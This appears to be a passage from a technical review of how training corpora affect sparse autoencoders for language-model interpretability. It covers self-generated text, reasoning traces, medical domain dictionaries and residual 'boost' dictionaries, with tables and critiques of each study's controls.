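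Wider dictionaries also need more varied text. When Koriagin and colleagues trained on 1.28 billion web activations in total, a dictionary with 16,000 latents needed about 20 million distinct activations, and one with 128,000 latents needed about 160 million. Widening a dictionary cannot add a concept that never appears in the web text. For other concepts, researchers could train dictionaries of several widths on several mixtures, with the same compute for each, to find out when adding specialized text is more efficient than widening the dictionary.

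## Training on text the model wrote, including reasoning traces

Most of the corpora discussed so far came from outside the language model under study, so they may contain material the model never learned. The model still computes an activation for every token of this text, and the SAE has to reconstruct it, so some latents may describe patterns in the corpus more than what the model has learned. The Pythia models with random weights were an extreme case. Using text the model wrote might reduce this problem, since a model can write only what it has learned to predict.

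### Sampling a corpus from the model

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tested this idea on seven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted each model with only the beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a text, and had it generate roughly 100 to 180 million tokens. They trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 to 18,432 latents on 100 million tokens of this text (150 million for Llama 3.1 8B), and others with the same settings on outside corpora. For each model and corpus, they trained two SAEs with different seeds.

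They expected unfamiliar text to make dictionaries less reproducible, so they mainly measured the fraction of decoder directions that matched between the two seeds. They paired the directions with the Hungarian algorithm and used a threshold of 0.7 to count matches. For clearly unfamiliar text, they used collections of instructions and answers with two Pythia models that had no instruction training.

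| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The model's own text ranked first both times, but for the smaller model it led Alpaca and Open-Instruct by only about 0.1 percentage points. Each figure comes from one pair of seeds, so the variation due to chance is unknown.

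Against web text, the model's own text usually lost:

| Language model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is familiar to these models and that the models' own samples were too narrow. The low figures for the larger models may also reflect short training, since Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries are still changing substantially at 50 million activations.

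Agreement between seeds is also an incomplete test of a corpus, because two SAEs trained on repetitive text could agree closely and still miss most of the model's features. Text unfamiliar to the model can also be useful. For example, chat text helped capture refusal with the base version of Qwen 1.5.

Across five test corpora, reconstructions from SAEs trained on FineWeb increased the models' loss more than reconstructions from SAEs trained on the models' own text. The FineWeb SAEs' scores also varied more between corpora. SAEs trained on the Pile did about as well as those trained on the models' own text, so the poor result for FineWeb is not evidence against web text in general.

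The researchers also trained classifiers on the SAEs' reconstructions for two sentiment tasks and one task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. SAEs trained on the model's own text gave the best accuracy in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task, including all six for grammar. However, accuracy averaged over all 18 combinations was 81.0% for the model's own text, 80.9% for FineWeb and 80.8% for the Pile. The model's own text beat the better web corpus by at most 2.0 points and trailed it by at most 6.7 points, on film-review sentiment with Gemma 2 2B.

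Finally, they counted "fake features", defined as latents that fire on more than 10% of the tokens in random token sequences. Autoencoders trained on the model's own text had the fewest for five of the seven models. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 68 of 16,384 latents were fake, compared with 88 when training on the Pile and 90 on FineWeb. This measure does not address the original worry very well, because a latent fitted to some peculiarity of a web corpus would rarely fire on random tokens and so would not count as fake. Also, a latent that fires on almost everything might still track something the model uses.

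The two exceptions were the Pythia models, and Cho and colleagues attribute this to the models' pretraining on the Pile. If that is right, self-generated text mainly substitutes for a pretraining corpus that outsiders cannot obtain, so there is less reason to use it when the corpus is public.

### What a model writes without a prompt

Self-generated text does not solve the problem of rare concepts. Suppose a model had learned its pretraining distribution perfectly and researchers sampled from the model without adjustment. A concept that appeared once in a billion tokens of pretraining text would appear about as often in the samples, so a corpus of 100 million sampled tokens would probably not contain it.

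Some sampling settings make rare material rarer still. A common setting, the temperature $T$, changes the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token to

$$q_i \propto p_i^{1/T}$$

At a temperature of 1, a token with probability 0.5 is 500 times as likely to be sampled as one with probability 0.001. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 makes it about 7,200 times as likely.

The FaithfulSAE samples from Gemma 2 2B contained 121 million tokens but left out about 17,000 of the 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, and they began with only about 1,000 different tokens. Web text of the same length would also miss some of the vocabulary, so the 17,000 figure is hard to judge without a comparison. To make the samples more varied, Cho and colleagues suggest raising the temperature or choosing first tokens more evenly.

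Sampling from a model also distorts how often common topics appear. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave models short prompts with no topic and classified the output. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model family, wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama's most frequent category was literature, at 9.1%, while Qwen often wrote multiple-choice questions. Much of the text degenerated into repeated phrases. An SAE trained on such samples from GPT-OSS would have many latents for code and mathematics, whatever people use the model for.

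*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) describes unprompted text from Qwen2.5 0.5B as concentrated on the kinds of text to which the model assigns the highest probability, unlike a general corpus.

Indirect evidence also suggests that a model's samples lack something real text contains. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, repeatedly trained Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B on their own output, and trained control copies on the same amount of real text. After five rounds, perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. Errors accumulate over the rounds, so a corpus sampled once from the original model should be less distorted.

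### The model's own replies and borrowed ones

Researchers can correct the choice of topics by having the model answer questions from real users, which also captures its behaviour in conversation, including refusals. McDougall and colleagues did this for Gemma Scope 2. Kissane and colleagues instead kept the replies already in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which other models had written.

The difference could matter because a borrowed reply can contain text that the model under study would rarely write. Suppose the model would refuse a request but the reply in the dataset complies. The SAE then trains on activations from the middle of an answer the model would not have given, instead of activations from a refusal. On the other hand, replies from 25 models are more varied than replies from one. They may also suit a researcher who wants to know how a model processes text written by others.

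The most direct evidence on SAEs comes from the two Pythia models, which had the same pretraining data. Cho and colleagues trained SAEs for each model on its own samples and on the other's:

| Model under study | Text from Pythia 1.4B | Text from Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 71.5% | 68.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 22.9% | 29.1% |

For both models, a larger fraction of SAE features matched across seeds when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text than on the other model's. The paper attributes this to the other model's text being less familiar. But for Pythia 1.4B, text from its larger sibling gave a lower matched fraction than Alpaca and Open-Instruct, which should have been even less familiar, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the order. The models also generated their text without prompts, so the experiment did not test training on replies.

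*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a comparison for a tool other than a sparse autoencoder, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. As part of its training, it learns to predict text from activations. When the researchers replaced web text in this task with reasoning written by the model under study, the average benchmark score over three seeds rose from 0.244 to 0.274. This changed both who wrote the text and what kind of text it was, so some of the gain may come from training on reasoning rather than from the model having written it.

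An SAE can work well when trained on replies that another model wrote. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that, of the datasets it tried for Llama 3 8B, LMSYS-Chat-1M gave the most effective latents for chat. The dataset is older than Llama 3, so Llama 3 wrote none of its replies. To measure how much it matters who wrote the replies, researchers could train two SAEs on the same prompts, one with the model's own replies and one with another model's, and repeat the refusal test.

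### Dictionaries for reasoning models

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a long trace in which it tries approaches, checks its work and changes course. Such passages are uncommon in web text, so an SAE trained on web text may have few latents for them. Researchers therefore often train SAEs for these models on reasoning traces.

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. Goodfire trained a general SAE on its own reasoning data and a second SAE on OpenR1-Math, a public set of mathematics problems with traces written by R1. The general SAE had latents for behaviours such as backtracking. In steering examples, turning up a latent for division changed the operation in a multiplication problem, and turning up one labelled "Answer Quickly" shortened the reasoning.

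More than 95% of R1's English traces start with "Okay,", and steering worked only after such an opening sentence. Different latents fired in the prompt, the trace and the final answer, so an SAE trained only on questions and final answers would miss much of what happens in the trace. Goodfire did not report results for an SAE trained on ordinary text, so its examples do not show which latents depended on the reasoning data.

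*Llama-Scope-R1-Distill*, a public release from Fudan University's OpenMOSS team, has the right design for such a comparison. It contains three sets of SAEs for a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on R1's output. One set was trained on web text, one on mathematical reasoning, and one on an equal mix of the two, each using 800 million tokens. The release includes the weights but no comparison of the sets. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, one latent from the mathematics set is automatically labeled "numeric values related to geometric calculations and equations", which describes a subject more than a step in reasoning.

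Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, did include an ordinary-text control. They studied the same fine-tuned Llama model and trained a ReLU SAE with 65,536 latents on a billion tokens, half from LMSYS-Chat-1M and half from OpenThoughts-114K, a set of reasoning traces written by R1. The Llama model therefore didn't write the traces, but it had been trained to imitate R1's output. The training windows were 1,024 tokens long, while the Llama model's own traces on one mathematics competition averaged about 12,400 tokens.

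To find latents for reasoning, they compared R1's traces with standard solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that were much more common in the traces. Words such as "maybe", "but" and "wait" are typical of this style. They then scored each latent by

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{near}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{near}}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{far}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{far}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{near}$ is the latent's average activity near any of the ten words, and $\mu_i^{far}$ is its average elsewhere. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the latent responds equally to all ten words. The researchers inspected the 200 latents with the highest scores and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

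For the control, they used the stage-wise method that Bricken and colleagues had applied to sleeper agents. They began with an SAE trained on the base model and web text, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning model, the reasoning data or both. They counted a latent as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any latent in the new dictionary.

| Model | Training text | Top 200 present | The 46 present |
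|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Web | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning | Web | 9% | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning, added before switching models | 78% | 60% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning, added after switching models | 73% | 51% |

The second and last rows give the clearest evidence that the text has an effect. Both use the reasoning model, and adding reasoning data raises the share of the 46 latents from none to about half. Seed variation is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

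The comparison between models is harder to interpret because the 46 latents come from an SAE trained on the reasoning model. If fine-tuning rotated the directions that represent concepts, the latents would not match the same concepts in the base model. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still conclude that the latents appear only after reasoning training.

Researchers can study reasoning without training an SAE on reasoning traces. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) studies two Qwen3 models using SAEs trained only on a sample of ordinary pretraining text. Training on reasoning traces may still change which latents a researcher finds.

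Using a different dictionary for each kind of text also makes it harder to tell whether a difference comes from the model or from the dictionaries. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on a reasoning model's activations with its traces (108 million tokens) and another on activations without them (65 million tokens). The latents they studied had a lower average activity in the dictionary for traces (about 9.0, compared with 11.7) but a higher maximum (75, compared with 60). They conclude that reasoning relies on a few intense latents, while direct answers use a more diffuse pattern. But the two SAEs also differed in batch size and number of passes over the data, so some of the contrast may come from the dictionaries. Running both SAEs on both kinds of text would help separate the two explanations.

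### Reasoning or its typical words

Galichin and colleagues selected latents by their activity near certain words, so some of those latents may detect the words rather than the reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this on the same SAE and on SAEs for several other models, including some Gemma Scope 2 SAEs.

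They first give a reason to expect it. Suppose that part of an activation during reasoning is a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", and the rest varies with the problem and the phrasing. If the varying part has total strength $b$ spread evenly over $m$ directions, each direction gets only a little of it. A latent is worth using only when the strength in its direction exceeds $\lambda/2$, so the sparsity penalty removes most of the varying part even if the dictionary contains all the right directions. The share of its squared strength that survives is at most

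$$\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the limit is 48% for 16 directions, 5% for 64 and less than 0.01% for 256. A cue of strength 1 in a single direction would still fire at 0.75. If reasoning is spread out in this way, adding more traces to the training text would not by itself produce a clean latent for it. The calculation assumes a fixed set of directions, however, and a trained SAE could learn latents for common combinations.

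The researchers chose the 100 latents in each dictionary that best distinguished reasoning traces from passages of the Pile. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each latent into ordinary passages. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45–90% of the latents fired noticeably more. In the SAE trained by Galichin and colleagues, this happened for 77% of the latents chosen using mathematical traces and 59% of those chosen using general ones, so training on reasoning data had not made its latents unusually resistant to isolated words.

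Its latents also separated reasoning from ordinary text less sharply than those from Gemma Scope 2. The average gap on the mathematical traces was 0.68 standard deviations, compared with 0.78–0.91 for the Gemma dictionaries, which were not trained on a dedicated set of reasoning traces. The language models differ too, so this does not show that reasoning data made the dictionary worse.

Some latents did not respond to inserted words. For 248 of these, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to write non-reasoning passages that made the latent fire strongly, and to paraphrase reasoning passages so that it nearly stopped firing. All 248 failed this test. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

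This is strong evidence against labelling any of these latents simply "reasoning", but the test is strict. Gemini could revise its examples up to ten times, and a search that persistent might also find exceptions for latents with widely accepted labels. Running the same test on latents with ordinary labels, such as the name of a city, would show how often those labels pass. The word test is also limited, because the model may represent a passage with "wait" inserted several times as real hesitation.

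Steering gives conflicting results. Galichin and colleagues amplified ten latents and report better scores and longer traces for seven of them. The best latent raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%, or from 16 to 20 of 30 problems. They had chosen nine of the ten for doing best on another mathematics benchmark, so the selection favoured latents that help. Ma and colleagues steered three latents in Gemma 3 12B, and none improved accuracy on either of two benchmarks.

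Even if turning up a latent reliably improved a model's performance, the latent might affect reasoning without representing it. Turning up a latent for "wait", for example, could make the model write the word more often, and writing it might then lead the model to check its answer.

Reasoning may also be easier to identify over a longer span than one token. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trains SAEs on 430,122 sentences from reasoning models' traces, averaging the activations in each sentence and allowing only three latents to fire on it. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* uses whole reasoning steps as the unit, on the grounds that token-level SAEs miss changes of direction. Averaging reduces the influence of any one word, but a sentence-level latent could still respond to a stock phrase, so it would need the same tests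 with paraphrases.

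## Training a dictionary on a single domain

Besides reasoning traces, researchers have trained dictionaries on single subjects such as medicine. A general dictionary divides its latents among everything on the web, so most of them are of no use to someone studying how a model answers medical questions. An SAE trained from scratch on medical text could use all of its latents for that text. Drori compares training from scratch with two other approaches in *domain specific saes*.

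### Medical dictionaries for Gemma 2

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions with their answers. About 94% of the questions came from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exams. The text contained roughly 50 million tokens, and training used 49 million, or about one pass. The dictionaries had 16,384 or 65,536 latents for the 2B model and from 16,384 to about a million for the 9B model.

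The researchers compared the medical SAEs with Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer. At every L0, explained variance was about 15–20% higher for the medical SAEs. Loss recovered was also consistently higher. Neither the paper nor a shorter summary by O'Neill and colleagues specifies whether the 15–20% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If a Gemma Scope SAE explained 70% of the variance, a relative increase of 20% would bring the figure to 84%, and an increase of 20 points would bring it to 90%. Either would be a large improvement for an SAE trained on less than a fiftieth as much text.

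The researchers also scored automated descriptions of latents from both dictionaries. These are some of their examples:

| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope SAE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | Forms of "get" | 0.99 |
| Femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Negation or lack of association | 0.97 | Mean, average and age | 0.97 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | "A" and "an" | 0.94 |
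| Catalase test for bacteria | 0.91 | Medical images | 0.91 |

The medical SAE's latents are more useful to a clinician, but their descriptions aren't more accurate. F1 averages 0.95 for both dictionaries across the published examples. The researchers chose these examples, so the table doesn't show how common each kind of latent is.

In a larger sample of up to 1,000 latents per dictionary, the medical SAE scored higher on average, but this is weak evidence that its latents are better. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs whose directions stayed close to random starting points scored 0.88 on a similar test, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the scoring procedure. For the medical comparison, the researchers scored latents on the medical SAE's own training text and left out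 those with fewer than 250 examples in it, so the scores don't cover the rarest latents.

### Linear and nonlinear error

O'Neill and colleagues also examined what each dictionary failed to reconstruct. They used a method from Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, which splits the error into two parts. The first step is to find the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation:

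$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad e \approx Bx$$

The linear part of the error is $Bx$, and the nonlinear part is the remainder, $e - Bx$.

A missing latent produces error that is a linear function of the activation. Suppose that features have orthogonal directions and that one feature, with unit direction $d$, has no latent. Whenever that feature appears with strength $a$, the error contains $a\,d$. Multiplying the activation by $dd^\top$ gives exactly this vector, so a linear prediction can recover it in full. A latent with a threshold produces nonlinear error. If it ignores strengths below 2 and reproduces larger ones exactly, a strength of 1 leaves an error of 1 and a strength of 5 leaves none, and no linear rule can match this pattern.

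In the general dictionaries that Engels and colleagues studied, a linear prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. It explained less for wider dictionaries, as expected if some of the linear error came from features without a latent. To test this more directly, they split the error from one Gemma Scope dictionary into its linear and nonlinear parts and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences are modest, so linear error is only a rough guide to missing features.

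For Gemma 2 9B, O'Neill and colleagues found that the error of the medical SAEs was harder to predict linearly than that of the general Gemma Scope SAEs. They concluded that the medical SAEs had learned linear structure that the general ones missed, and that their remaining error was smaller and mostly nonlinear.

Their own measurements complicate the last point. They report that the nonlinear error was a larger share of the activation's total variance for the medical SAEs. That share is roughly

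$$(1 - \text{explained variance})(1 - R^2)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the error that the linear prediction explains. Take a general SAE with an explained variance of 70% and an $R^2$ of 0.5. Its nonlinear error is 0.30 × 0.5, or 15% of the total variance. A medical SAE with an explained variance of 82% and an $R^2$ of 0.1 would have 0.18 × 0.9, or about 16%. The total error has fallen from 30% to 18%, but the nonlinear part has grown slightly. In this example, all of the improvement comes from the linear part.

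### Whether the dictionary covers the domain

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires. The error analysis cannot establish this because it averages over tokens, and rare diseases barely affect that average.

The reconstruction scores have a different weakness, because the test text resembles the training text of only one dictionary. In the experiment on Qwen 1.5, each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on. A medical SAE should therefore score better on medical exam questions even if it has learned few new medical concepts. The paper also doesn't describe a held-out set of questions, although memorisation is probably limited because the SAEs were trained on the text only about once.

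Some of the gain may come from the exam format. The researchers put every example into the same structure so that the SAEs would not have to learn many layout features, but this made the one remaining format very common. The examples average about 256 tokens. If each contains six labels (for the question, four options and the answer), about one token in 43 is a label. An SAE trained on these examples would easily learn latents for such frequent tokens, while one trained on web text would be unlikely to have latents for this exact layout.

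The widest dictionaries probably also had too little text. With a million latents and 49 million tokens, they had only 47 training tokens per latent. Koriagin and colleagues found that widening a dictionary helps much less when training is short. On web text, going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents raised explained variance by 6.7 percentage points with 1.28 billion training tokens, but by only 3.4 points with 128 million. If the need for distinct activations kept growing in proportion to width, a million latents would require more than a billion, about 26 times as many as the medical SAEs had, though a single subject might need fewer.

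The medical dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B also became less sparse as they got wider. Their target L0 rose from 20 to about 650, far above the range Google recommends for its own release. A dictionary that uses hundreds of latents per token may reconstruct activations well, but it is hard for a person to interpret.

Several controls would help separate these explanations:

- **Other medical text.** Testing both dictionaries on clinical notes and textbooks would show whether the gain extends beyond exam questions.
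- **Other exams.** An SAE trained on law or history questions in the same format would show how much of the gain comes from the layout.
- **A matched general SAE.** Training on 49 million tokens of web text, with the same width, L0 and code, would remove differences in training between the medical SAEs and Gemma Scope.
- **A second seed.** Paulo and Belrose found large differences between SAEs trained on identical text, so a latent that appears only in the medical dictionary may owe its presence to chance.
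- **A list of concepts.** Researchers could choose a few hundred diseases and drugs of varying frequency and check which have latents, as Templeton and colleagues did for chemical elements.

A comparison with a much wider general dictionary would also be useful, since a wider dictionary can learn some of the same concepts. Even if the general dictionary did as well, the medical one would take far less compute to train. SAE training compute grows roughly with width times tokens, so a general dictionary with a million latents and 16 billion tokens would take about 5,000 times as much as a medical one with 65,536 latents and 49 million tokens.

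### Text that is too narrow

An SAE trained on narrow text can learn a single latent for a combination of concepts that would be more useful as separate latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". The sparsity penalty favours such combined latents, as it also does when concepts always occur together.

Suppose a corpus mentions ten kinds of injury in ten parts of the body. A dictionary could describe every case with 20 latents, one for each injury and one for each body part, or with 100 latents, one for each combination. A dictionary trained on web text would have thousands of other concepts to represent, leaving less room for the 80 extra latents. Medical text contains fewer other concepts, and each combination is more common in it. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, a million live latents would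 cover concepts that occur about once in a million tokens, or 49 times in the medical corpus. A phrase repeated in a few dozen exam questions could therefore get its own latent.

Some concepts may also always appear together. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare this to someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and uses one word for both, "sidewalktree". Their proof that an SAE recovers a model's most common features assumes that, for any two features, each sometimes appears in the text without the other, unless one concept implies the other.

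The medical SAE's femur latent may be an example. Both published passages for it describe fractures, so it could represent the bone or only injuries to it. Text about healthy anatomy or fossil skeletons would distinguish the two, but an exam corpus may contain little of either.

O'Neill and colleagues instead expect a narrow domain to reduce splitting and absorption. They did not measure either one directly, and they consider the usual absorption test, which uses the first letters of words, unsuitable for medicine. Other evidence is mixed. Koriagin and colleagues found that absorption rose at two of their three dictionary widths as they added more distinct web activations, so more varied data does not always give cleaner latents. Peng and colleagues found that some broad concepts lost their latent as the dictionary widened and regained it at a larger width. Splitting may therefore depend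 partly on width and sparsity, whatever the text.

### Other domains and use outside them

Many studies of a single subject use general dictionaries. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) uses Gemma Scope to study financial text, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) uses existing SAEs to distinguish faulty code from corrected code. Neither paper compares these dictionaries with one trained on its own subject.

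*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether a general dictionary does worse on medical text. With MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, a Gemma Scope 2 SAE explained 99.72% of the variance on 100 medical prompts and 99.74% on 100 general ones. This seems to leave little for a medical dictionary to improve, but a few very large activations may dominate the variance, in which case the SAE could miss many concepts and still score this high.

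The best-controlled test of a domain dictionary outside its training text comes from research on search. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained TopK SAEs on embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole passage. They trained on one collection of clinical questions and passages and tested on five other medical collections, using three embedding models and three seeds. The loss also encouraged similar latents for a question and the passages that answer it.

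On the training collection, the SAEs found relevant passages better than the original embeddings did. SAEs trained without the extra reward did much worse, so most of this improvement depended on the reward, and the improvement is not evidence that domain text itself helps. On the other collections, sparse versions lost less performance than versions that used as many latents as the embedding had dimensions. When at most 256 latents fired, the smallest dictionary was best or tied for best on every collection, including the training one.

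Part of a domain dictionary should still be useful elsewhere. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs for two embedding models on five bodies of text and found that any two dictionaries shared 26–59% of their latents. But longer training on one subject may reduce what carries over. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a set of dictionaries trained only on code, includes versions saved after 50 million and 110 million tokens. On the model's reasoning text, the earlier versions scored −8.5% and the later ones −16% on a reconstruction measure that the release does not define. The release has no dictionary trained on general text, so it is unclear whether specialising in code caused the decline.

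## Adapting an existing dictionary to a new domain

A team can adapt a general dictionary to a new domain by continuing to train it on domain text, or by leaving it unchanged and training extra latents to capture what it misses. The two methods can improve reconstruction by similar amounts but produce very different latents.

### Three ways to learn from textbooks

In 2024, Drori compared three methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2B, a model from the first Gemma generation. The starting point was a general dictionary trained on web text, with 16 times as many latents as the activation has numbers, or about 33,000. The domain text came from textbooks, with 1 to 10 million tokens for each subject, such as high-school biology or college mathematics. Drori tried:

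- fine-tuning the whole general dictionary on the textbooks;
- training a small dictionary of about 4,000 latents on the textbooks from scratch;
- freezing the general dictionary and training a small one, also with about 4,000 latents, to reconstruct what the general one misses.

The last of these is a residual dictionary. The idea is that the general dictionary already handles common features, such as "this token is a verb", so the new latents can represent the new domain.

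To compare the methods, Drori measured how much of the damage done by the general dictionary remained:

$$\frac{L - L_{clean}}{L_{general} - L_{clean}}$$

Here $L_{clean}$ is the language model's normal loss on the textbooks, $L_{general}$ is its loss with the general dictionary's reconstruction in place, and $L$ is its loss with the adapted dictionary's reconstruction. If these are 2.5, 2.9 and 2.6, the ratio is 0.1/0.4, so adaptation has removed three quarters of the loss that the general dictionary added.

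At the same L0, fine-tuning and training from scratch gave slightly better reconstruction than the residual dictionary. The L0 for the residual method counts latents from both dictionaries. Someone who cared only about reconstruction would have little reason to choose the residual method.

Drori ran all the dictionaries on OpenWebText and counted how often each latent fired. The fine-tuned dictionary's frequencies were almost identical to the original's, while a typical latent in the residual dictionary fired much less often than one from either of the other methods. Drori also looked for each latent's closest counterpart in the general dictionary. Fine-tuned latents had very close counterparts, especially when compared by encoder weights. The fine-tuned latents fired most strongly on the same passages as before fine-tuning, so a person reading those passages would give them the same labels.

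Fine-tuning can lower the loss without producing any new latents. Suppose a physics concept adds a vector of length 10 at an angle of 20 degrees to the nearest latent's direction. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the latent's best reconstruction misses a part of length $10\sin 20°$, or 3.4, for a squared error of 11.7. If fine-tuning rotates the latent's direction by 10 degrees toward the concept, the squared error falls by about three quarters, to 3.0, but the new direction still has a cosine of 0.98 with the old one. If the encoder stays the same, the latent fires on exactly the same text.

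Drori and a colleague then rated 100 random latents from the residual dictionary for college mathematics and 100 from the one trained from scratch, without knowing which dictionary each latent came from. They scored a latent 0 if it was unrelated to mathematics, 1 if it was loosely associated with it (such as a latent for the word "dimension") and 2 if it was strongly associated with it (such as a latent for the base case in a proof by induction). The residual latents tended to score higher, and the results were similar for biology textbooks. Across the two subjects, the raters marked 22 of 200 residual latents as particularly nice, compared with 7 of 200 from the dictionaries trained from scratch. One residual latent, for associativity, did not fire on OpenWebText at all.

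The ratings were subjective, and the experiment covered one model and a few subjects. Still, the residual dictionary had the most distinctive latents of the three despite having the worst reconstruction, which is another reason not to judge an adaptation by its loss.

### Adding latents for what the general dictionary misses

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tested a residual dictionary on a much larger scale and called the method SAE Boost. The general dictionary turns an activation $x$ into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and leaves an error $e$. The residual dictionary reads the same activation but tries to produce the error:

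$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

$$\hat{e} = W^{res}_{dec}\,\sigma(W^{res}_{enc}\,x + b^{res}_{enc})$$

where $\sigma$ is the step that sets most latents to zero. Training minimises $\|e-\hat{e}\|^2$ plus a sparsity penalty, with the general dictionary frozen. In use, the two outputs are added, so the final reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. The residual decoder has no fixed offset, which means it adds nothing when none of its latents fire.

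The researchers gave each residual dictionary 1,024 latents, of which, on average, about five fire per token of domain text. They trained each one on a billion tokens from one domain. For Qwen2.5 7B, they first trained a general dictionary on FineWeb-Edu, and for Llama 3.1 8B they used one from Llama Scope.

| Domain | Language model | Explained variance before | After | Loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
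| Chemistry | Qwen | 57.1% | 71.6% | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Chemistry | Llama | 55.1% | 70.2% | 1.208 | 0.995 |
| Russian | Qwen | 45.5% | 72.5% | 4.716 | 2.060 |
| Russian | Llama | 65.7% | 71.3% | 2.538 | 2.411 |
| UN debates | Qwen | 69.3% | 77.4% | 2.464 | 2.279 |
| UN debates | Llama | 66.8% | 75.6% | 2.350 | 2.240 |

The loss figures appear to be the language model's total loss with the reconstruction in place. Without the model's normal loss on the same text, they don't show how much the reconstruction still raises the loss.

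The benefit of adding a residual dictionary depends on how well the original dictionary already explains the new text. The Qwen dictionary was trained on English educational pages and explained less than half of the variance on Russian text. It explained even less on Japanese, where the residual dictionary raised explained variance from 34.8% to 69.5%. The Llama Scope dictionary already explained much more of the variance on Russian, and adding a residual dictionary raised it by only 5.6 points.

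On general web text, adding a residual dictionary changed explained variance and loss by less than 1%. Several residual dictionaries could also be used together. With the chemistry, Russian and UN dictionaries all attached to the Qwen dictionary, explained variance on UN debates was 77.0%, compared with 77.4% when only the UN dictionary was attached.

Some of the new latents seem to represent chemistry that the general dictionary lacked. One represents oxygen in chemical contexts, and the three general latents closest to it represent numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. Automated descriptions of the chemistry latents also scored higher than those of general latents (0.75 compared with 0.67 on one test), but the researchers tested the chemistry descriptions on chemistry text and the general ones on web text, and the two may not be equally easy to describe.

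Part of the gain could come from having more latents, whatever text they were trained on. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs one after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones, to reduce reconstruction error without changing the domain. Training another 1,024 latents on the errors from web text and testing them on UN debates would show how much of SAE Boost's gain depends on the domain text. The existing added latents hardly fire on web text, which suggests that much of the gain does depend on it. O'Neill and colleagues offer indirect support from medicine, where Gemma Scope's errors on clinical text still contained linear structure that more latents could capture.

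### Why the residual is not essential

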